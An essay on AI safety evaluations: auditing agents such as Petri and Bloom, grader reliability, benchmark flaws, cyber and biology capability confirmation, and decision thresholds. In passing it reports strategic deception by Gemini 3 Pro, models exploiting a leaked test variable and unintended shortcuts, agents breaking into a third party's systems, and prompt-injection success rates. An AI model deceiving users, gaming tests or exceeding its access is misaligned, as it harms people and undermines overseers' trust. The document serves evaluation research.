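Red-teaming usually starts from something harmful that the attacker wants, but an auditing agent also looks for misconduct that nobody requested, such as lying to a user about finished work. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to put the target model in. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. If a line of conversation is unproductive, the auditor can rewind and try another. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on a list of traits, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. Anthropic says testing a new hypothesis this way takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

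In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. These scores are far from independent, since they all come from the same 181 situations. Anthropic also warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could bring out a given trait, which is largely arbitrary. A developer could use Petri to find that a new model deceives users less than the last one, but not to learn how often it will deceive them once deployed.

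Anthropic designed a second tool, Bloom, to measure one chosen behavior in depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes its four stages. In the first, *understanding*, a model reads the researcher's description of the behavior and works out what to look for. In *ideation*, it invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out. In *rollout*, an agent acts out each scenario with the target, simulating both the user and the tools. In *judgment*, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom's main result, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

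Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom can detect known problems by instructing Claude models to show ten different quirks and hiding the instructions from the auditor and the judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from their ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom is sensitive to traits added on purpose, but traits that arise by accident in training may be harder to bring out.

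The choice of auditor also affects the score. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the model with a quirk called "increasing pep" scored only about 1 point higher for that quirk than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points higher when other auditors ran them. A developer who chose GPT-5 could have concluded that the quirk was absent.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. According to Anthropic, version 3.0, from May 2026, incorporates Bloom and has an add-on that runs tests inside the software a model would be deployed with. This added realism is meant to stop models from recognizing that they are in a test, but it can also cause misses. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic made its temptations more realistic by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. Some models then overlooked them, and a model that never notices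 a chance to misbehave gets the same low score as one that notices and declines.

### How often are graders wrong?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare graders' labels with people's. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label machine-written text as hateful or not. They used 7,838 samples that people had labeled for an earlier benchmark and 900 new ones they labeled themselves. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 answers, each labeled by majority vote among three people.

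Three papers that introduced new tests also reported smaller human checks. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labeled 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two, without seeing Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 simulated counseling dialogues. Gupta and colleagues hand-labeled 40 Bloom transcripts.

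| Study | Grader | Cases labeled by people | Sensitivity | Specificity or other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, earlier samples | GPT-5-mini | 7,838 | 92% | Specificity 82% |
| Becker and colleagues, new samples | GPT-5-mini | 900 | 92% | Specificity 91% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 596 | 97% | Specificity 84% |
| Gao | Three small general-purpose models | 596 | 6% to 65% | Specificity 87% to 99% |
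| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 | Not given | Kappa 0.86 |
| *MHSafeEval* | A language model | 100, less those with neutral verdicts | 92% to 95% | Precision 79% to 94% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 40 | Not given | Rank correlation 0.86 |

The specificities follow from the two studies' published counts and rates. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order cases. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

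Some of these figures probably overstate how well the screens perform. *MHSafeEval* left out dialogues on which an expert was neutral, which are likely to be the hard ones. Gupta and colleagues had refined their judge's prompt by studying the mistakes of the two Claude models that later performed best. Gao did not tune the prompts for the three small models, so their results may understate what they can do, and their low sensitivity is weak evidence about larger models.

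In the study by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's specificity was higher on the new samples than on the earlier ones, but its precision fell from 82% to 79% because the prevalence of hateful samples dropped from about 46% to 26%. Specificity probably rose because a third of the new outputs were refusals or similar non-answers, which are easy to recognize as harmless and were excluded from the earlier set.

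Accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. The grader disagreed with people on 36% of the new samples from OPT, an older Meta model that sometimes rambles, and on none of those from two recent OpenAI models, which mostly refused. A combined measure of the grader's precision and sensitivity varied by subject, from 0.75 for text about Asian people to 0.96 for text about Christians. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are more consistent on explicit harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though it did not measure whether people agreed with them.

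Graders have done worst on inputs unlike those used to validate them. Schwinn and colleagues collected answers that four models had given under several kinds of attack. StrongREJECT's grader flagged some as harmful, and people labeled 6,642 of those. Only 1,437 were harmful, so 78% of these flags were wrong. Four other graders did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. One was the HarmBench classifier, which had been right 90% of the time in Gao's study. In this study, on answers to plain harmful requests, it was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

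The drop would be smaller in ordinary use because of how Schwinn and colleagues chose their cases. One grader had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in their sample, so easy cases such as plain refusals were missing. Their results apply best to a grader that rechecks another grader's flags, and suggest that it would do so badly. Using several graders did not solve the problem, since on some requests the four agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. All four date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first grader missed, because people labeled only the answers it had flagged.

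Graders can produce false negatives for other reasons too. A judge model has usually had safety training, and *ADVERSA* warns that this may make it score cautiously and undercount successful jailbreaks. Gao found that adding harmless wording around an unchanged harmful answer often reversed the verdicts of the small general-purpose models.

### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

Some errors occur even if the grader is perfect. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests, an internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, for this reason. With a fixed cutoff, a saturated test produces false positives because it flags every new model, including any that are no more dangerous than the last. A screen based on changes in score, like Google's, could produce a false negative by missing a real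 gain in ability, since the old and new models both have near-perfect scores.

Tests of safe behavior can saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer reveals their remaining weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on OpenAI's test of resistance to prompt injection through connectors, which link a model to outside services. But Gray Swan, using different attacks and situations, estimated that at least one of 15 injections would succeed against the same model in 27% of cases. Someone who relied only on OpenAI's test would have thought the model almost immune. OpenAI has since dropped the test.

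*Contamination* means that a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. In a capability test, it produces false positives because remembered answers can look like skill. OpenAI suspected this of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In a safety test, contamination produces false negatives, since a model may have learned to resist the particular attacks in the test without becoming any safer against others. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

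New test material helps with both contamination and models' rising ability. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, uses 19 programs that its makers wrote privately. Anthropic gives both problems as reasons for building tools such as Bloom, which writes new scenarios for each run. Two models may therefore not face quite the same test, but Bloom can be set to use fixed wording when an exact comparison matters more.

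### Refusals that look like inability

A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets no credit, just like a model that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the kind people usually learn by doing the work, has 60 multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, which is below the test's 80% threshold. OpenAI also calculates a *refusal-adjusted score*, which counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. This raised the result to 54 questions, or 90%, which is above the threshold.

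The unadjusted score risks a false negative, because someone might get past the refusals with a jailbreak. The adjusted score risks a false positive, because Astra might not have known the answers to all 16 questions it refused. SecureBio excludes refusals from the calculation, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. That assumes the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. For its most severe biological threshold, OpenAI avoids most of this guesswork by also testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

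### Faulty scoring and leaked clues

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in the software that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. For each of 183 known flaws, the model has to produce an input that triggers it. The public grader runs the input on the flawed version, a version with that flaw patched and the latest version, then checks whether the intended source files caused the failure. OpenAI used this grader for the GPT-5.6 results it published in July 2026, but later found that the grader could not trace causes accurately enough, which led to an "error ceiling." If this means that even a model that solved every task could not have received a perfect score, the grader was producing false negatives by rejecting valid solutions. Poor tracing could also produce false positives by crediting a model for triggering a different flaw.

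For Astra, OpenAI added a second agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended files stops the input from working. If it does, those files contained the flaw. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. The tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, one of its tests of AI research ability, partly because some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. Such problems lower every model's score and make a false negative more likely.

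Two biology tests that OpenAI retired with Astra had subtler faults. In one, the model had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to *transcription factors*, proteins that switch genes on and off. A family of specialized models called BPNet predicted how well each sequence would bind, but nobody made the sequences in a laboratory. OpenAI compared the results with designs from Ledidi, a freely available tool. Astra beat Ledidi on 11.27% of the 550 tasks.

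A high score on this test would mean only that BPNet predicted strong binding. A model that had learned to imitate BPNet's mistakes could produce false positives, sequences that score well but don't bind. A good design that BPNet underrated would count as a failure. OpenAI expected false positives to become a bigger problem as models improved, and now prefers tests based on laboratory measurements.

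The other test gave the model five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target protein, and the model had to identify which ones did. Exactly one of the five attached each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this, so that it could not just pick the best of the five. However, a variable name in the test software included "single_true." Transcripts showed that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out from this that only one protein attached.

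A leak like this tends to produce false positives. Once a model has the information that there is one binder, it can pick a candidate at random and be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI's warning level was only 30%. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, so there was no false alarm. But if a correct answer means naming the one binder, both did worse than random picking, so their scores may partly reflect how they answered, for example by naming several candidates or none. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, since scores this low would not have revealed it.

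## What counts as confirmation, and how far can it be trusted?

Screens with faults like these are tolerable if a better test follows. A test can be better in three ways. It can use a different method, so that it doesn't repeat the screen's mistakes. It can come closer to the harm people fear, for example by having a model attack real software instead of practice problems. It can also be run by people outside the company, who have less reason to hope for a particular result.

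The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments uses "confirmatory" for assessments that check the developer's own work. An outsider repeats the developer's tests, reviews their design, or examines the argument that leads from the results to a safety claim. If outsiders use their own methods, the Forum calls this a *robustness* assessment. This second kind is closer to what a forensic chemist means by confirmation, because repeating the color test on the same powder would not identify it.

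Repeating a test can expose a coding error, or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But if a model has memorized a benchmark's answers, an outsider who reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score. A review of the test's design might catch the problem, but as the Forum acknowledges, reviewers who only read documents will miss errors that appear when the test runs.

Outside evaluators can also choose which risks to look for. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, gave this as one advantage of independence in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025. It still thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

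### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

The case of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can move from a worrying screening result to a settled judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

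On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and discussions with experts. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI required staff to pause any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and had monitors check the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

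The benchmark scores could not establish whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, but the 41 software flaws it uses were already public, and one transcript showed how memory could raise the score. Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. A criminal could use a recalled flaw to attack out-of-date software, but the Critical threshold depends largely on unreported flaws.

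OpenAI therefore built a fresh set from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model still ran its own code on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and used two zero-days. The new set made contamination a poor explanation for Astra's high scores. It was still a screen, though, with the same format and target software as the old benchmark. The two zero-days were stronger evidence than the score, since they could not have been described in Astra's training data.

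The expert-led tests came much closer to meeting the definition. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task). The experts could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Human researchers ordinarily do both when they work with AI tools, so a success with that help would not have shown what the model could do alone.

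Astra's first working attack was on a browser build that lacked some of the released product's protections. The experts discovered this only afterwards, and then had Astra adapt the attack to the official release. If they had stopped at the first attack, they would have overstated the model's ability, even though the test was expensive and they had watched it throughout. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

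On September 1, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards, having delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it built and tested those safeguards.

### What the outside tester saw

Those tests were all OpenAI's own, but Irregular, a security company, also designed challenges and tested Astra on them. In one set, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

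This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but the test conditions differed. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, whereas OpenAI gave the model web access and a large team of subagents. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. When two capability tests disagree, a verified success deserves more weight than a failure, because a model can fail for many reasons unrelated to its ability.

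The word "many" in OpenAI's definition is harder to satisfy, and the definition gives no number. OpenAI described successes by its own team on one browser and one operating system, and Irregular added attacks on targets that were not fully hardened. Someone could accept all of these results and still doubt that they amount to many hardened critical systems. OpenAI based the designation on the evidence as a whole. The expert tests therefore established that Astra could do something very dangerous, but not exactly how widely it could do it.

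### How Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google decided that the model was still below the dangerous level. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model passed the threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. On two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers did not intend. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them.

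The evidence for clearing Gemini 3 Pro came mainly from 13 newer challenges. These simulate a whole attack with several successive stages, whereas each of the original challenges tested a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The model completed none of the new ones. Google called these results preliminary, and its cybersecurity experts reviewed them before the company decided that the model had not reached the critical capability level. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

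Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This makes the zero more convincing, but there were only 13 challenges. If they were a random sample from a larger collection, a model that could solve a fifth of that collection would still fail all 13 about one time in 18. The new set was also less independent of the old one than Astra's expert-led tests were of ExploitBench, because Google built both sets with the same outside partner and both are scored by whether the model captures a hidden string.

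A bigger difficulty is that the test measures whether a model can complete an attack alone, while Google's critical level concerns how much the model helps attackers. Google argues that automating even part of the key skills could make attacks cheaper. A model that could do every stage of an attack except one would score zero on the new challenges, yet a human attacker could supply the missing stage. Gemini 3 Pro's zero is good evidence that it could not carry out such attacks alone, but the number of stages it completed would be more useful for judging how much it would help a person.

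Outside testers also examined the model. They found that it did some well-defined tasks faster than people but struggled with hard ones, and Google's security team judged this consistent with the company's own tests. The testers chose their own methods, but they worked on a similar, earlier version of the model, and Google interpreted their findings. Google also interpreted a more troubling result from outside evaluators, who reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not stealthy enough and did not understand its own situation well enough. They may well be right, but confirmation is only partly independent when the developer that commissions the evidence also decides what it means.

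### A trial with real laboratory work

Nobody can confirm a biological danger as directly as OpenAI confirmed Astra's hacking ability. The closest substitute is an uplift trial in which people do real laboratory work on a harmless stand-in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far, which the nonprofit Active Site ran over eight weeks in summer 2025.

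The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. In 39 four-hour sessions, participants tried to complete laboratory tasks without instructions or human help. Three of these tasks, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. The scorers did not know which group had made each sample.

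Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting novices' chances by three-quarters to more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. "No significant difference" accurately reports the main result, but the data fall well short of showing that the models had no effect.

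Other measures from the trial suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. Even so, the models of mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little, and a very large effect on this kind of work is improbable.

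### Why did the benchmarks suggest more?

Benchmark scores had pointed to a much larger effect. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also do far better with a model when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which the group with models scored 0.534 and the group without them 0.582. This may be because everyone was given the key scientific paper, and finding it would have been the models' main contribution.

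Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Some of what a beginner needs is also easier to show than to describe in text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, since 40% of the group with model access never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which counts somewhat against the idea that more practice with chatbots would have closed the gap.

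A later analysis of the same trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, puts more of the blame on the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the DNA task for SecureBio and the research organization RAND. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a stock and choose a way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having asked for the right ones, but many of those 56 had also asked for wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used a wrong method.

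That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did, about twice the 21% success rate that the original count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better.

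This affects how the trial's results bear on benchmarks. If poor manual skill were the main obstacle, a higher score on a written test would mean little, and developers could discount it for years. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models would remove that part, and higher benchmark scores might be an early sign of this. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, goes further and warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. All of these critics work with SecureBio, which writes virology benchmarks and so has some stake in the answer, but the notebooks are still better evidence than general views about how hard laboratory work is.

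### Results that arrive late and age quickly

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR's account from a researcher who helped run it. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark but less than the $2.9 million for another. Time and skilled staff were scarcer than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. UK AISI expected the most intensive of its own three tiers of testing to take several weeks.

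Evaluators under pressure look for quicker methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. A rubric listed 14 things a workable protocol should contain, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection noted that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that it could therefore conclude only that neither model gives novices material help.

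That is a strong conclusion to draw from a weak test. A small sample and an outlier make it as hard to show that a model doesn't help as to show that it does. The Frontier Model Forum lists this mistake, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, among common flaws in safety arguments. Reflection might still be right if every plan fell far short of the rubric, but the support would then come from how poor the plans were, and the comparison between the two models would add little. The company has since begun wet-lab trials for more capable models.

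The most careful evidence tends to concern the oldest models, and even a well-run trial may describe models that developers have already replaced. In medicine, researchers have run dozens of randomized trials of language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review.

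Google faced this problem when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Its biological assessment considered preliminary results from Active Site's trial, whose participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google acknowledged the difference in models and treated the trial as a useful signal alongside its own tests of the new model. That was reasonable in November 2025. The same approach would be harder to defend for a model released a year later, particularly if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved.

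Negative results go out of date sooner than positive ones. If a 2025 model had clearly helped novices to make a virus, a developer could assume that a stronger successor would help them too, unless new safeguards prevented it. A finding that the 2025 model did not help doesn't show that its successor won't.

METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the benchmarks, which would still screen each model between trials. Adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants and laboratory are in place. The proposal works only if a developer can correct a mistake, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. METR also warns that a trial may understate the danger, since outsiders can spend months building tools around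 a model and learning to use it well.

### Can experts fill the gap?

Where no trial exists, developers depend more heavily on expert judgment, and Active Site's trial gave an unusual chance to check it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 77 people made before the trial's results were known. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

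| | Web only | Web and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Perhaps people who do something every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, so this is poor evidence that virologists are generally worse forecasters. But it does show that a panel of specialists can be badly wrong about the quantity that a biological threshold depends on. Despite its low power, the confirmatory test was useful because it measured beginners' success rate, which people had only guessed at before.

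The experts changed their views only slightly after the trial. Parry and colleagues asked them before and after it to estimate the chance of a large disease outbreak in 2028 caused by people, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. However, the experts had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of these changes.

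Experts also disagree when they only have to judge an answer in front of them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 answers that language models gave to messages the research team had invented about mental health problems. Their agreement, measured by a coefficient that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong judgment could do the most damage.

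More training with the rubric might not have helped much. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their ratings. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings gives a compromise that matches none of their views. Experts who differ this much can't all be as accurate as the imaginary reviewers in the 10,000-transcript example, who wrongly confirmed only 1% of the harmless transcripts.

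The level of agreement among three psychiatrists on one difficult subject cannot establish how well experts agree in general. Reviewers in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) agreed much more about how harmful answers were. Their agreement ranged from 0.53 for one company's model to 0.82 for another's, on a different scale where 1 is also perfect agreement. Agreement is easier still when the outcome can be observed directly. Experts can see whether an attack on a browser runs, and OpenAI's experts needed judgment mainly to decide whether the target was a fair one.

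### No perfect reference standard

To measure how often a confirmatory test is wrong, evaluators would need a more accurate test to compare it with, but every acceptable test stops short of the real harm. Active Site's participants, for example, did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced the steps separately without combining them into one project. Even such limited tests can do harm. Earlier in 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark broke into a third party's systems, in an incident that did not involve Astra.

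An imperfect reference standard can make a good screen look bad. Suppose 25 models really do double novices' odds of success in the laboratory, and a benchmark correctly flags all 25. Trials with the same 36% chance of detecting such an effect would confirm about nine of them. An evaluator who trusted the trials would wrongly count the other 16 flags as false alarms, and might raise the benchmark's cutoff and miss dangerous models in future.

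Cybersecurity comes closest to having a true reference standard, but only for positive results. If a model produces a working attack on the released version of a browser, that proves it can make one, while a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed that time with the tools and hours the testers gave it.

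## Where should the threshold between tiers be set?

Confirmatory tests take too long to run on every case, so evaluators have to decide how worrying a screening result must be before they run one. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous cases but takes up more of the experts' time with harmless ones. The right cutoff depends on how likely danger is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### A cutoff based on costs

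Suppose a confirmatory test costs C and is always right, while missing a dangerous case costs L. Both can combine money, time and harm, as long as they use the same unit. For a case with probability p of being dangerous, testing costs C, and not testing costs p × L on average. The case should therefore go to the confirmatory test when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a missed dangerous case causes a loss 200 times the cost of a confirmatory test, the cutoff is a 1/200, or 0.5%, probability of danger, so even a case that is 99% likely to be harmless goes to the experts. If the confirmatory test catches only 90% of dangerous cases, it avoids only 90% of the loss, so the cutoff rises to 0.56%.

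Most screens produce a score, not a probability. Each score has its own likelihood ratio, just as a flag does. A probability above C / L is the same as odds above C / (L − C), so by Bayes' rule a case should go on when

likelihood ratio > [C / (L − C)] × [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

Of the 10,000 transcripts in the first section, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 1,085. Suppose the grader now gives each transcript a high, middle or low score, and the 1,085 flagged transcripts are those that score high or middle.

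| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 200 | 28.6% | 39.6 |
| Middle | 15 | 790 | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| Low | 5 | 8,910 | 0.06% | 0.06 |

If a miss counts as much as 200 expert readings, the experts should read every group whose ratio exceeds 99/199, or about 0.5, which means the high and middle groups. That takes 1,085 readings and leaves five misses, for a total loss equivalent to 2,085 readings. The loss would be 4,280 if they read only the high group and 10,000 if they read everything. If a miss counted as much as only 20 readings, the ratio would have to exceed 5.2, and the experts should read only the high group. The same would be true if a miss still counted as much as 200 readings but harm were ten times rarer.

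Few people can put a number on how bad it is to miss a harmful transcript. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability p that the condition is present and working out how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting. That ratio is (1 − p) / p. For the middle group it is 790/15, or about 53, so a developer only has to decide whether missing a harmful transcript is at least 53 times as bad as reading a harmless one. Nixon and colleagues apply this to a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics would make sense only if undertreating her were at least about 16 times as bad as overtreating her. They thought it was not, and recommended waiting.

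For whole models, the possible losses are enormous. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, an average loss of $2 billion. If confirming cost only the $1.9 million spent on Active Site's laboratory trial, the cutoff would be about 0.1%, and it would be hard to argue that any new frontier model fell below it. If waiting for the trial also cost the developer $200 million in delayed sales, the cutoff would be about 10%. Apart from the trial's cost, the figures in this example are invented, but they show how much the cutoff depends on the cost of delay. The developer bears most of that cost, while the public would bear most of the harm, so a developer that counted only its own losses would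 set the cutoff too high.

The same arithmetic can show that a screen is pointless. A test makes sense only if its result could change the decision, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues for rapid malaria tests. With the 0.5% cutoff and the example grader's accuracy, if a model's prior probability of danger is above 8.3%, the probability stays above the cutoff even after a negative screen. Evaluators who gave a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous should therefore run the confirmatory test whatever the screen showed.

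### When to act without confirming

A developer can also act on the screen alone, for instance by adding safeguards. Doctors have the same choice when they can treat without testing. In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out two thresholds for this choice. Below the *test threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

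Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both. Let B be the benefit of acting on a dangerous case, F the loss from acting on a safe one, and T the cost of the test:

Test threshold = [(1 − specificity) × F + T] / [(1 − specificity) × F + sensitivity × B]

Test-treatment threshold = [specificity × F − T] / [specificity × F + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

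The 2013 European guidelines on coronary artery disease advise against testing patients whose chance of having the disease is below 15%, and advise diagnosis without further noninvasive tests above 85%. The formulas give the same thresholds for a free test with 85% sensitivity and specificity if B equals F. Böttcher and Felder point out that the guidelines leave out the cost of testing and implicitly treat the two mistakes as equally bad. If B were ten times F, the thresholds would fall to 1.7% and 36%.

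Suppose that, for an AI developer, acting on a dangerous model is worth 200 times the cost of a confirmatory test, and acting on a safe one wastes 20 times that cost. A test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is then worth running when the probability of danger is between about 0.7% and 47%. Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds. A test with that sensitivity that wrongly flags 5% of safe models is worth running only when the probability of danger is between 2.7% and 12%. Above 12%, the developer should add safeguards without waiting for the test, because a negative result would too often be wrong.

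A developer can add safeguards first and run the trial afterwards. The upper threshold still matters because, when a screening result exceeds it, a reassuring trial result would not be strong enough to justify removing the safeguards.

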